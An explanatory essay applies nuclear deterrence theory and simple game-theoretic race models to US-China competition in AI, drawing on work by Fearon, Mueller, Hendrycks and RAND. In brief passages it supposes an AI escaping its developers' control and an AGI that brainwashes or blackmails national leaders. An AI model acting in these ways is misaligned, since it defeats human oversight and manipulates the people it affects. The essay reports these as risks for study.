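# Deterrence, defence and rival AI programmes: from foreign states to foreign labs

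## The actors and the basic ideas of deterrence

Deterrence means discouraging a rival from an act by making it expect that the act will fail or do the rival more harm than good. Strategists worked out most of the theory in the 1950s and 1960s, with two nuclear-armed governments in mind. In recent years officials, scholars and AI companies have applied its vocabulary to artificial intelligence, writing of races, threats, sabotage and defence. The main parties are the United States and China. Much of the argument concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all of them.

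Governments owned the nuclear weapons of the Cold War, but companies build today's most advanced AI, sell it to the public and sometimes give it away. A rival programme, meaning any foreign effort to build advanced AI, may therefore be run by a firm with shareholders and customers. It is far from obvious that deterrence, as a theory of threats between governments, works on a firm.

### The governments and the labs

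The leading American frontier labs (the developers that train the most capable models of their time) are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, all private-sector businesses. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI belongs to SpaceX, and a non-profit foundation oversees OpenAI's commercial arm. OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for stock-market debuts in October 2026, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). The federal government deals with these firms mostly from outside. The Commerce Department controls which chips may go to China, and its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models, including Chinese ones.

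80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* sorts Chinese developers into technology giants (Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance) and start-ups such as DeepSeek and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax are also start-ups. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies, ByteDance is privately held, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund. Z.ai has both commercial and state ties. Its benchmark scores move its share price, as Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* notes, and Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, lists Tsinghua University, a state institution, as co-developer of its GLM-4.6 model.

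An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, a national security outlet, objects to Washington's habit of treating Chinese AI development as one state-directed effort. MiniMax earns roughly 70% of its revenue from selling model access abroad, and DeepSeek published its models to attract researchers. But the article also reports that the Chinese government reviews models before their public release. Because Chinese labs have commercial motives but are also supervised by the state, knowing who owns a lab is not enough to determine who could order it to stop.

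The two sides are very unequal in compute, the processing power that trains and runs models. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI. Anthropic alone spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Most Chinese labs also release their best models as open weights, which anyone can download and run, so no threat can recall a model after its release.

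### How far apart the best models stand

In late November 2026 the strongest public American model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, and the strongest Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. The figures come from Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. The index combines results from many benchmarks (standard test sets) into one number. Artificial Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, in ways that partly disadvantaged Chinese models, so the 18-point gap does not establish a trend.

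The gap is more often measured in months, by how long ago American models reached the scores that the best Chinese models get now. Tom's Hardware cites an Epoch AI comparison of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 that puts the gap at six to seven months. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, another composite of many benchmarks, Epoch AI found a similar average gap of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and placed it about eight months behind the frontier. Six to eight months is a reasonable working figure for the 2026 gap in general capability between publicly released models.

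Some estimates of the gap are much smaller. The Business Times reported on 5 October that Bloomberg Intelligence put the lag at 3%, down from 15% earlier in the year. The 3% figure compares DeepSeek's score of 81.1 on the LiveBench benchmark with Anthropic's 83.4. But a percentage difference in scores doesn't measure a lag in time, and when strong models already answer most questions correctly, their scores will be close even if they differ widely on harder work.

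Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July, compares very differently with American models depending on the test. It beat the top Anthropic and OpenAI models in front-end coding tests by the evaluator Arena, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). A week later, the British and American government testing bodies published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a corporate network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that required turning a known software flaw into a working attack, those American models gained the ability to run any code they chose in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. These results are preliminary and come from a small set of tests. Kimi K3 could still do harm, since it completed the whole network attack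 once in ten attempts.

Public release dates may understate the American lead over Chinese labs. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to that lead because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. This is one author's estimate. Two other figures deserve less weight because The Cipher Brief gives no source for its gap of two to three months, and the nine months in the Tom's Hardware headline is a projection.

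### Four relationships that the word "rival" runs together

A company launched Kimi K3 as a product, but Axios reported the launch under a headline about China and America. Within a week, DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) described new threats from the Trump administration and accusations of intellectual property theft. It is unclear from this coverage whether the rivals were companies, states or both.

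On one view, the actors are two states, the United States and China. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper for Congress's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a contest over AI that "will shape the global balance of power for decades". Classical deterrence theory is about parties like these two governments, which have intelligence services, nuclear weapons and the power to sign treaties.

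Washington's dealings with Moonshot or Zhipu differ from its dealings with another state, because a government can cut a foreign lab off from chips or customers and the lab has no comparable way to hit back. Tom's Hardware reported that Zhipu delayed its planned releases after the Commerce Department tightened its rules on Asian data centres that rent computing power to Chinese firms. Beijing may retaliate on a lab's behalf, but that would make it a dispute between states.

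Labs also confront foreign labs directly. An Anthropic post that sketches two scenarios for 2028 says Chinese models are close to American ones because of talent, loopholes in export controls and "large-scale distillation attacks". Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, often stronger, model. Several leading Chinese labs reject the distillation charge, and Anthropic, as their competitor, has an interest in the answer. As a business, Anthropic can close accounts and hide its models' reasoning, but it cannot fine anyone or seize anything.

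Lastly, a lab's own government may be its regulator, customer and protector all at once. Anthropic presents tighter export controls as part of the better of the two futures it describes, which amounts to a company seeking state help against competitors abroad. Foreign rivals also feature in arguments about domestic rules. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, by the GovAI researcher Qian, quotes him and reports that nobody she asked in Washington had a clear answer to how large a lead would be enough.

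### Deterrence, compellence and the security dilemma

The political scientist Glenn Snyder, in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), distinguished two ways of discouraging an attack. Deterrence by punishment threatens the attacker with harm in return. In January 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced that the United States would answer communist aggression with massive retaliation at places of its own choosing, which might be far from the original attack. Deterrence by denial makes the attack unlikely to succeed. NATO's ground forces in West Germany served this purpose to the extent that they could stop an invading army from taking territory. Punishment deters only if the target believes that the defender will carry out the threat, perhaps at the risk of great harm to itself. Denial depends less on such belief, because the defences are already in place.

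*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) applies the distinction to AI. In his chapter, Karl Mueller considers how a state might avert attacks on its AGI projects. Denial would mean hardening or concealing the facilities, and punishment would mean threatening retaliation. He adds reassurance, such as agreements to share technology, which makes leaving the project alone more attractive than attacking it. Punishment is a weaker deterrent to cyberattacks and sabotage, which can remain covert, because a state cannot retaliate before it has settled attribution, that is, who carried out the act and who is responsible for it.

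Thomas Schelling, an economist, coined the word compellence in *Arms and Influence* (1966) for threats meant to make a rival stop or undo something it is already doing. In October 1962 an American naval blockade could keep more Soviet missiles from reaching Cuba, but it could not remove the ones already there. President Kennedy needed a demand backed by the prospect of attack to get those removed, along with a secret promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Compellence is usually harder than deterrence because a compelled party has to give way publicly and by a deadline, while a deterred party can claim it never meant to act. AI labs are already training models, so demanding that a rival halt a training run is compellence, whereas deterrence would mean demanding that it not start one.

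John Herz named the security dilemma in a 1950 article, "Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma". Steps that one side takes for its own safety make the other side less safe, so the other side responds, and both may end up worse off. The usual illustration is the naval race between Britain and Germany before 1914, although historians disagree about how defensive Germany's aims were. Robert Jervis, in "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978), argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage and whether an observer can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones. Such preparations are hard to tell apart in AI. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argue that its civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical.

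A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive attack responds to a strike that the attacker thinks is imminent. The standard example is Israel's raid on Egyptian airfields in June 1967, when Egyptian troops were massed in Sinai, though how imminent an Egyptian attack was remains disputed. Schelling described the mechanism in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) using an armed householder and an armed burglar, each of whom might shoot solely because he fears the other is about to. A preventive attack is meant to stop a future shift in power. Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in June 1981 to keep Iraq from acquiring a nuclear weapon years later, and no Iraqi strike was under way. An attack on an unfinished AI project would normally be preventive.

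### What makes a threat work

A threat restrains its target under four conditions: the target can tell what is forbidden, the threatener detects violations, the threatened harm outweighs the gain, and the target is spared if it complies. People tend to forget the last condition, but Schelling insisted on it. A threat to shoot someone if he takes another step works only if he also believes that standing still will save him.

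A little algebra shows how the conditions depend on one another. Let G be the target's gain from going ahead and C the cost of the threatened response. Let p be the chance that the threatener detects a violation, q the chance that it then carries out the threat, and r the chance that the target suffers the same cost even if it complies. Going ahead is worth G − pqC to the target, and complying is worth −rC. The target complies when

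G < (pq − r)C.

Suppose that p is 0.8, q is 0.5 and r is zero. The threatened punishment must then exceed two and a half times the gain. If r rises to 0.3, it must exceed ten times the gain, even though detection and resolve are unchanged. If r reaches pq, which is 0.4 here, no punishment is large enough to deter. A vague prohibition weakens deterrence mainly by raising r, because a target that cannot tell what is prohibited may be punished for something it believed was permitted.

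All of these quantities are the target government's own estimates, and it may misjudge any of them. Mueller likewise argues that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, whatever its actual state. A government convinced that AGI would bring permanent dominance will put G very high, and few threats will seem severe enough to deter it.

### Mutual assured destruction and the ABM Treaty

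The nuclear stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union met these conditions unusually well. Under mutual assured destruction, each side kept enough weapons safe from a surprise attack, many of them on submarines, to destroy the other in reply. The forbidden act was clear, and radar and satellites could detect a large launch. No gain from attacking could match the loss from retaliation, and a side that held its fire had good reason to expect the same in return. Missile defences threatened this arrangement, because a state that could shoot down a weakened reply might be tempted to strike first, and its rival would build more missiles to get through. The two governments therefore signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty in 1972, which limited each to two defensive sites of up to 100 interceptors. A 1974 protocol cut this to one site. Each side checked compliance largely by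 satellite and agreed not to interfere with the other's satellites. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

AI proposals have borrowed the ideas that shared vulnerability restrains rivals and that rivals might agree to stay vulnerable. The best known, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), would have states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them. Nuclear deterrence would still operate alongside any such scheme. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AGI would not give any state a reliable way to destroy a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons in a single strike, or a perfect defence against them. No state could test such a system under real conditions, and the opponent could respond with decoys, randomised movements, computers cut off from outside networks and other means of delivery. If he is right, even a state far ahead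 in AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

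## How a rival's AI programme comes to be seen as a threat

A foreign model that scores higher on a benchmark does not by itself endanger anyone. To see a threat to national survival in it, an official has to accept five claims in a row:

1. The rival leads in AI models.
2. The lead lets it start an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without human researchers, so that each generation builds the next.
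3. The recursion opens a wide gap in capability.
4. The gap gives the rival new weapons or economic dominance.
5. The weaker state can no longer defend itself.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes a well-known case for most of this chain. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They start from the premise that there is no authority above states, so each must look after its own security and watch how strong the others are becoming. On this view, a rival's growing power causes alarm even if the rival means no harm.

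### How good the evidence is for each step

The lead in models is the best documented, with American labs roughly six to eight months ahead of Chinese ones in 2026. But Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what the lead is in, how large it is and how long it will last. One country could have the best model for mathematics while the other has AI in more of its factories, cars and hospitals. In his view, an advantage matters when it changes what one side can do to the other, for instance by allowing cyberattacks that the victim cannot detect or recover from. By that standard, the British and American cyber tests of Kimi K3 are more informative than any general index.

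Much of the evidence for the recursion consists of plans. Mint (2026) reports that Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, told employees in July that the company would spend two years working towards AI systems that can improve themselves. Such a plan shows that a serious lab thinks a recursion is possible, but not that it will work or how fast it would go. Karl Mueller, writing in September 2025 in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and his definition of AGI includes the ability to improve itself. AI has advanced quickly since then, so his date may be too late.

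People worry about a lead of only a few months because a recursion could make it much larger. Suppose that the follower reaches every stage seven months after the leader. At the present pace, the leader is ahead by seven months' worth of progress. If a recursion made research ten times faster, the leader would make 70 months' worth of progress, almost six years at the old pace, before the follower's own recursion began. This result depends on the factor of ten, which is arbitrary. The real factor might be well below ten, because research needs experiments and experiments need chips. China's shortage of chips could make the gap wider, while copying and espionage could make it narrower. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection, expect no substantial time gap between the major powers at important milestones. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large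 or lasting it was, which makes a dramatic gamble less attractive.

Turning a lead in AI capability into economic or military power takes longer than simple calculations imply. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI which can do the work of skilled staff turns capital into labour, so a nation's economic power may come to depend on how good its AI systems are and how many chips it has to run them. This is plausible, and the United States has far more chips than its rivals. Military power is harder to gain from AI. James Fearon points out that even a brilliant design for a drone swarm needs factories, production processes and a military that has learned to use it, and that each of these involves thousands of small decisions on which people disagree. Mueller assumes that integrating AGI into armed forces and economies will take more than a few years.

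The delay matters because, in the example above, the follower is always seven months behind, however fast research goes. If both states take equally long to build a new weapon, the leader has only seven months to exploit it before the follower has it too. A follower with more factories might field the weapon first. Economic dominance depends less on timing, but it does not disarm rivals.

The weakest claim is the last one, at least when the weaker state has nuclear weapons.

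A rival programme can also look threatening even if the rival is not expected to win. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a state hurrying for superiority might lose control of its own AI and endanger every other state. This would take a powerful system and poor safeguards, but not a superweapon. The same concern applies equally to a state's own programme.

### Subnuclear dominance and strategic monopoly

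Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could project power widely and subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence remained in place. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, electromagnetic-pulse devices that disable electronics, and next-generation drones. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance and could do what it liked with its rivals. That might happen if AI exposed submarines at sea, located every mobile missile launcher, or made possible a missile defence that stopped any retaliation.

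In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect superintelligence to speed up all military innovation, and they compare a state that alone possessed it to the Spanish conquistadors facing the Aztecs. The comparison leaves out that smallpox and large armies of indigenous allies contributed much to the conquest, and that the Aztecs had no means of destroying Spanish cities. They list weapons that superintelligence might produce but do not estimate how likely any of them is. The list ends with weapons that nobody has yet imagined, which no evidence could rule out.

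Fearon objects to this reasoning in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He writes that if we may assume AGI has any power that physics allows, there are infinitely many threats and no defence against them. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all work on AI everywhere immediately. Racing to get such powers first would also make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with them. He proposes asking instead what a superintelligence would struggle to do.

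### Could AI remove nuclear vulnerability?

A strategic monopoly over a nuclear-armed rival requires either destroying its whole arsenal in a first strike or having a nearly perfect defence against the weapons that survive. Fearon considers both unlikely.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Suppose there are 200 such targets and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each. If the chances are independent, it destroys all of them only about 13% of the time (0.99 to the power of 200). Even at 99.9%, at least one target survives about 18% of the time, and one surviving submarine can carry enough warheads to destroy many cities. The attacker would not know these percentages, because it cannot rehearse the operation against the real targets. AGI might produce better simulations, but Fearon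 doubts that anyone could tell whether they were better or badly misleading.

The defender can also make the attacker's problem harder without AGI. Decoys multiply the targets, and an attacker cannot predict a route that a general chooses by tossing a coin in private. Fearon reports a suggestion that, if the oceans did become transparent, the nuclear powers could put missile submarines in large inland lakes such as Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Qinghai Lake, where enemy anti-submarine forces could not reach them.

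The arithmetic assumes that failures are independent, but a cyberattack that took over the network linking leaders to their weapons might disable all 200 at once. Fearon's answer is for the defender to air-gap critical computers, cutting them off from outside networks, and to use printed code tables for messages that must still travel by radio. He adds that the disruption would probably be temporary, so the attacker would need to follow it with bombing or the overthrow of the government. The Stuxnet worm did cross an air gap, probably on a USB drive, and damaged Iranian centrifuges. But damaging some centrifuges over many months is far easier than disabling an entire arsenal at a chosen hour.

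Missile defence faces a different difficulty because nuclear weapons do not have to arrive by missile. A state that feared a perfect shield could smuggle small devices into the rival's cities or release underwater drones near its ports. Russia's worries about American missile defence and the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty already seem to have contributed to its work on Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop. Fearon also notes that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia to attack airfields. The raid suggests that smuggled weapons can get around a state's defences, but it also hit bombers that can carry nuclear weapons, so the same method could threaten the forces a state needs to retaliate.

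Fearon concedes several points. He is not sure what could be done about an AGI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, though he doubts that nuclear weapons would then be among the most pressing problems. His argument applies to forces that a state has arranged to survive an attack, and some states may be slow to rearrange theirs. One-sided superiority in cyber operations could give a state a large advantage in conventional war, at least briefly. If AI weakened existing deterrents, states would build more weapons to restore them, which is expensive and has its own risks.

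His argument is convincing against a strategic monopoly but much less convincing against subnuclear dominance, which by definition leaves nuclear deterrence in place. He compares a pre-nuclear war to a wrestling match that the stronger side wins, and a confrontation between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. North Korea has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy, but it can outbid the United States over its own survival because it cares more. However, it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over a hacked bank. A state far behind in AI might therefore suffer cyberattacks or lose territory it regards as marginal, and still be safe from invasion. Taiwan is the difficult case for China and the United States because both might consider it vital.

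If Fearon is right, governments have little reason to make large sacrifices in a race or to attack a rival's programme for fear of a wonder weapon. He worries more about individuals and small groups using AI to make biological or chemical weapons or to spread distrust, and he thinks the United States and China have some common interest in stopping them from making such weapons.

### Acting on a false belief

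None of this prevents a war if leaders believe otherwise, since on Mueller's account stability depends on their beliefs. Leaders who think that falling behind threatens their state's survival may be strongly tempted to attack preventively, whether or not the decisive weapon could ever exist. The editors of the collection by Kreps and colleagues draw the same conclusion from reading Fearon and Mueller together. A disarming strike enabled by AGI may be technically impossible, but fear of one could still start a war. The 2003 invasion of Iraq is a precedent, since the United States invaded largely over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist.

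Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, even by a leader who believes the odds have improved, because few political prizes would justify the risk. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack. Mueller worries more about limited and deniable attacks, such as sabotage, which leaders may think they can get away with. An error about AGI's powers is more likely to lead to sabotage than to nuclear war, because sabotage seems to carry so little risk.

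Mueller advises the leading state not to oversell what AGI could do militarily when its rival is already insecure. He doubts that Washington could follow this advice even if it tried, because companies and individuals who want investment have good reason to oversell AGI and are much louder than the government. In a later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that belief in an overwhelming and lasting first-mover advantage drives an all-out race, which poses serious security risks for the United States.

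Chinese leaders may hold none of these beliefs. Mueller suggests that they might be content to wait for Americans to reach AGI first, and then copy the result and apply it better. They might also doubt that Washington could control a private lab's AGI. Beijing would then have little reason to sabotage American work, but strong reason to spy on it.

### American controls as Beijing describes them

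The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China on grounds of national security. In September 2026, President Trump wrote, "We are leading China, and all others, and will continue to do so," as Mint reported. An American official can see this as a sensible precaution against an authoritarian competitor, while Chinese officials describe it as an attempt to hold their country down.

Xi Jinping made the complaint in general terms when he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. In the Xinhua transcript, Xi's *Full text* (2026), he called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept in the field of AI" and putting one country's security above that of others. Without naming the United States, he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country". In the same speech he called for laws, monitoring and emergency systems to keep AI under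 human control, so he was objecting to who defines AI's security risks rather than denying that they exist.

China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, was more specific in an article of 13 September for a magazine that China's internet regulator runs. Cowhig (2026) translated the opening in *2026*, where Chen calls AI "a new arena for strategic rivalry among major powers" and urges self-reliance. Chen's concern was that the leading AI powers might restrict access to technology in the name of national security and "monopolize" industry standards, according to Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026). He also wrote that hostile use of AI could endanger China's political and ideological security, with deepfakes and automated accounts spreading rumours. Much of what he fears is therefore a threat to Communist Party rule, a concern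 that the American debate about superweapons hardly touches. The article is good evidence of how Beijing's security apparatus reasons, although a security minister has an institutional interest in finding threats.

China's Foreign Ministry responded the next day to American calls for slower AI development, which Anthropic's Dario Amodei had just combined with a demand for continued chip controls. Mint reports that a ministry spokesman called the appeals "fearmongering" and part of a Cold War playbook. Exame's *Chefe de espionagem da China alerta que IA pode ameaçar segurança política* (2026) attributes the Cold War charge to an editorial in the state-owned Global Times, and quotes the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, only in milder language about open and inclusive development. Whether the charge came from the ministry or the newspaper, Beijing saw a proposal presented as caution as a plan to preserve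 American dominance.

The security dilemma shows most clearly in China's response to Mythos, an Anthropic system that finds software flaws automatically. Such a system can help a bank repair its own computers or an intelligence service break into someone else's. *Șeful serviciilor secrete din China se teme că AI poate amenința puterea* (Dima, 2026), citing the Guardian, reports that Chen named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber among the new threats to China's cybersecurity. Mint reports that Beijing reacted to Mythos with alarm and pressed Chinese companies to match it, and in August Z.ai said it had. If Z.ai's claim is true, American networks now face a capability that China hurried to build partly because an American company had built it first.

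American chip controls have had a similar effect. They spurred China to develop its own technology and intensified the rivalry, according to the Associated Press report *China's Xi Calls for More Global Efforts to Guide AI* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026). *Xi Jinping vows to make AI for all* (The Business Times) reports that Beijing has earmarked two trillion yuan, about $295 billion, over five years for a national network of data centres. American technology leaders planned to spend $725 billion on AI in 2026 alone, so China is spending far less, although its data centres cost less to build. Each government has also begun to treat its own models as something to keep from the other. Washington pressed Anthropic and other labs to limit foreign access to advanced models, and Chinese officials discussed similar limits with Alibaba and other firms.

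American policy explains only part of this. In 2017, five years before the main American chip controls, China published a plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030, and it would probably want its own chip industry in any case. The controls have also held Chinese labs back, as intended. In a security dilemma, the first side's measures can still work, but the other side's response offsets part of the gain.

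Some Chinese scholars think the damage can be limited. Lu and Cai (2025), in *Trump Administration 2.0 and the New Stage of China-US AI Competition*, describe American policy as centred on national security and increasingly reliant on sanctions, but still see scope for the two countries to cooperate on AI safety, technical standards and stopping the spread of intelligent weapons. Su and Jia (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱*, blame part of the problem on comparing AI to nuclear weapons. They argue that the comparison hides real differences in how the two technologies work, and that the Cold War picture that comes with it leaves out everyone except the United States and China.

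### One race or several

Seeing a rival's lead as a threat assumes that both countries are racing towards the same goal. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that Chinese developers are racing to make other kinds of progress because of constraints on their industry and Beijing's policy priorities. A Brookings podcast episode, *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?*, also starts from the two countries' different strategies.

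Official policy supports this reading. China's "AI Plus" initiative aims to spread AI through the whole economy and government. Cowhig lists its six domains as science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation, and none of them is a project to build superintelligence. Even Chen, the security minister, calls for an emphasis on applications in his September article. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reports, from information released before the Shanghai conference, that AI had reached an adoption rate above 80% in major Chinese industries. This is weak evidence unless we know what counts as adoption, which could be as little as one chatbot in one office. Hürriyet Daily News' *China's Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026) cites officials as saying that daily use of AI in China, counted in tokens (the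 fragments of text that models process), rose more than a thousandfold in two years.

However, Z.ai and other Chinese companies say they are pursuing AGI, and Z.ai has a project aimed at the recursive self-improvement that American strategists fear. The Chinese government is also short of chips, so it has reason to praise cheap, widespread AI whatever it would prefer. Most likely, the Chinese state focuses mainly on adoption while some Chinese labs try to build frontier AI.

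If that is right, Washington may be misjudging both the danger and how to respond to it. If Beijing mainly wants AI in its factories, it loses less when an American lab reaches the next milestone first, so it has less reason to attack that lab. The United States could also slow down somewhat without giving China a decisive weapon. But it could keep its lead in models and still fall behind economically. Jeffrey Ding's *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) argues that countries have historically gained more from spreading technologies like electricity widely than from inventing them. Sabotage would do little against a competitor that spreads AI this way, because thousands of firms would be using existing models and there would be no single project to disable.

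However, American conduct, among other things, could change China's priorities. Before Mythos, matching an American system for finding software flaws was not an urgent national task in China. If Chinese leaders came to believe in a decisive first-mover advantage, they could redirect chips and money from adoption to frontier development. The two countries would then be in the single race that American officials already describe.

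## Why rivals speed up: the race as a game

Two governments can end up racing even though both would rather slow down. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, shows how. In the simplest version of the race, two players each choose once whether to race or hold back, without knowing the other's choice. Racing means going faster by taking less care over safety. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only its own choice, so players can get stuck in an equilibrium that both dislike.

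The best-known case is the prisoner's dilemma, which Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Police question two suspects separately. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both stay silent. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) says that people who want the United States to race to AGI see the contest with China in the same way. On that view, a country does best if it races alone and worst if it holds back alone, and both countries do better if neither races than if both do.

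### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Winning the race is worth 100 to a country, losing it is worth −50, and mutual restraint is worth 40 to each. A catastrophe is worth −1,000 to both, whoever causes it. It has probability p if one country races and 2p if both do. A country that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. The expected payoffs are:

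- racing alone: 100(1 − p) − 1,000p = 100 − 1,100p
- both racing: 25(1 − 2p) − 1,000 × 2p = 25 − 2,050p, where 25 is the average of 100 and −50
- holding back against a racer: −50(1 − p) − 1,000p = −50 − 950p

Suppose that p is 1%. If its rival holds back, a country gets 89 by racing and 40 by holding back. If its rival races, the country gets 4.5 by racing and −59.5 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so even if neither country makes a mistake or wishes the other harm, both race and get 4.5 each. They would have got 40 each if both had held back.

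Restraint becomes the better choice once p is high enough. If the rival holds back, restraint is better when 40 exceeds 100 − 1,100p, or when p is above 60/1,100 (about 5.5%). If the rival races, restraint is better when −50 − 950p exceeds 25 − 2,050p, or when p is above 75/1,100 (about 6.8%).

| p | Racing alone | Both racing | Holding back against a racer | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 89 | 4.5 | −59.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
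| 3% | 67 | −36.5 | −78.5 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 6% | 34 | −98 | −107 | Do what the rival does |
| 8% | 12 | −139 | −126 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

Between 5.5% and 6.8%, the countries are in an assurance game. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both Nash equilibria, and the outcome depends on trust. At 6%, a country that holds back gains 6 if its rival does the same (40 instead of 34) and loses 9 if the rival races (−107 instead of −98). It should hold back only if it thinks the rival is at least 60% likely to hold back too.

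When p is 3%, both countries race even though each expects to lose by it. Mutual racing has a negative expected payoff from about 1.2% upwards, but racing remains the better reply until p reaches 5.5%. Between those values, a higher p lowers the expected payoff of mutual racing but doesn't lead either country to slow down.

The thresholds depend on the invented payoffs. If a catastrophe were ten times as bad, they would fall to about 0.6% and 0.7%. The upper threshold also depends on the assumption that a second racer adds to the danger. If catastrophe were equally likely with one racer or two, a country whose rival was racing could not reduce the risk by holding back, so racing would be the better reply however large p was.

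### What the players believe

Nobody knows p, so each government acts on its own estimate. If one government puts p at 1% and the other at 8%, the first races and the second holds back, whatever each expects the other to do. Alarm in only one government therefore doesn't stop the other from racing, and may let it win.

Two governments with the same estimate of p can still distrust each other and race if neither knows that the other is worried. Governments that both put p at 6% would hold back if each were confident that the other would too. But if each suspects that the other's estimate is 1%, each expects the other to race and so races too.

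Beliefs about the value of winning matter as much. A government that valued winning at 300 instead of 100 would race against a restrained rival at any p below 20%. Exaggerating what AGI could do militarily can therefore turn an assurance game back into a prisoner's dilemma, which is another reason for Karl Mueller's advice not to oversell it.

### Does a bigger danger slow the race?

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), describes a similar game with letters instead of numbers. The country that develops AGI first receives A. The other receives B, which is smaller but still positive because that country can adopt the technology later. If either country accelerates, both lose an amount c, which stands for dangers such as misuse, loss of control and war. The countries have equal chances of being first if they choose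 the same pace. If only one accelerates, the other’s chance falls to x.

If a country accelerates while its rival keeps to the normal pace, its chance of being first rises from 0.5 to 1 − x. That increase is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this value exceeds c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger, they are in what the RAND report calls a coordination game and the worked example calls an assurance game. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.2, the dividing line is c = 24.

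Mutual racing remains an equilibrium in this model however large c becomes, because c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their result would change if a second racer added to the risk. A second racer probably would add to it, because two hurried projects give two chances of losing control of an AI system. Whether it would double the risk, as in the worked example, is unknown.

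Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, draws a bleaker conclusion about a race that is already under way. A catastrophe hurts leader and follower equally, so the harm cancels out when a country compares deploying its AI now with waiting. A worse catastrophe deters no one and only enlarges what Tan calls the "suicide region", the conditions in which rational players deploy even though they expect a negative result (much like the 3% row of the table). Accidents short of extinction would not stop the race either. Tan would make whoever deploys unsafe AI pay for the damage, or have the winner share the prize.

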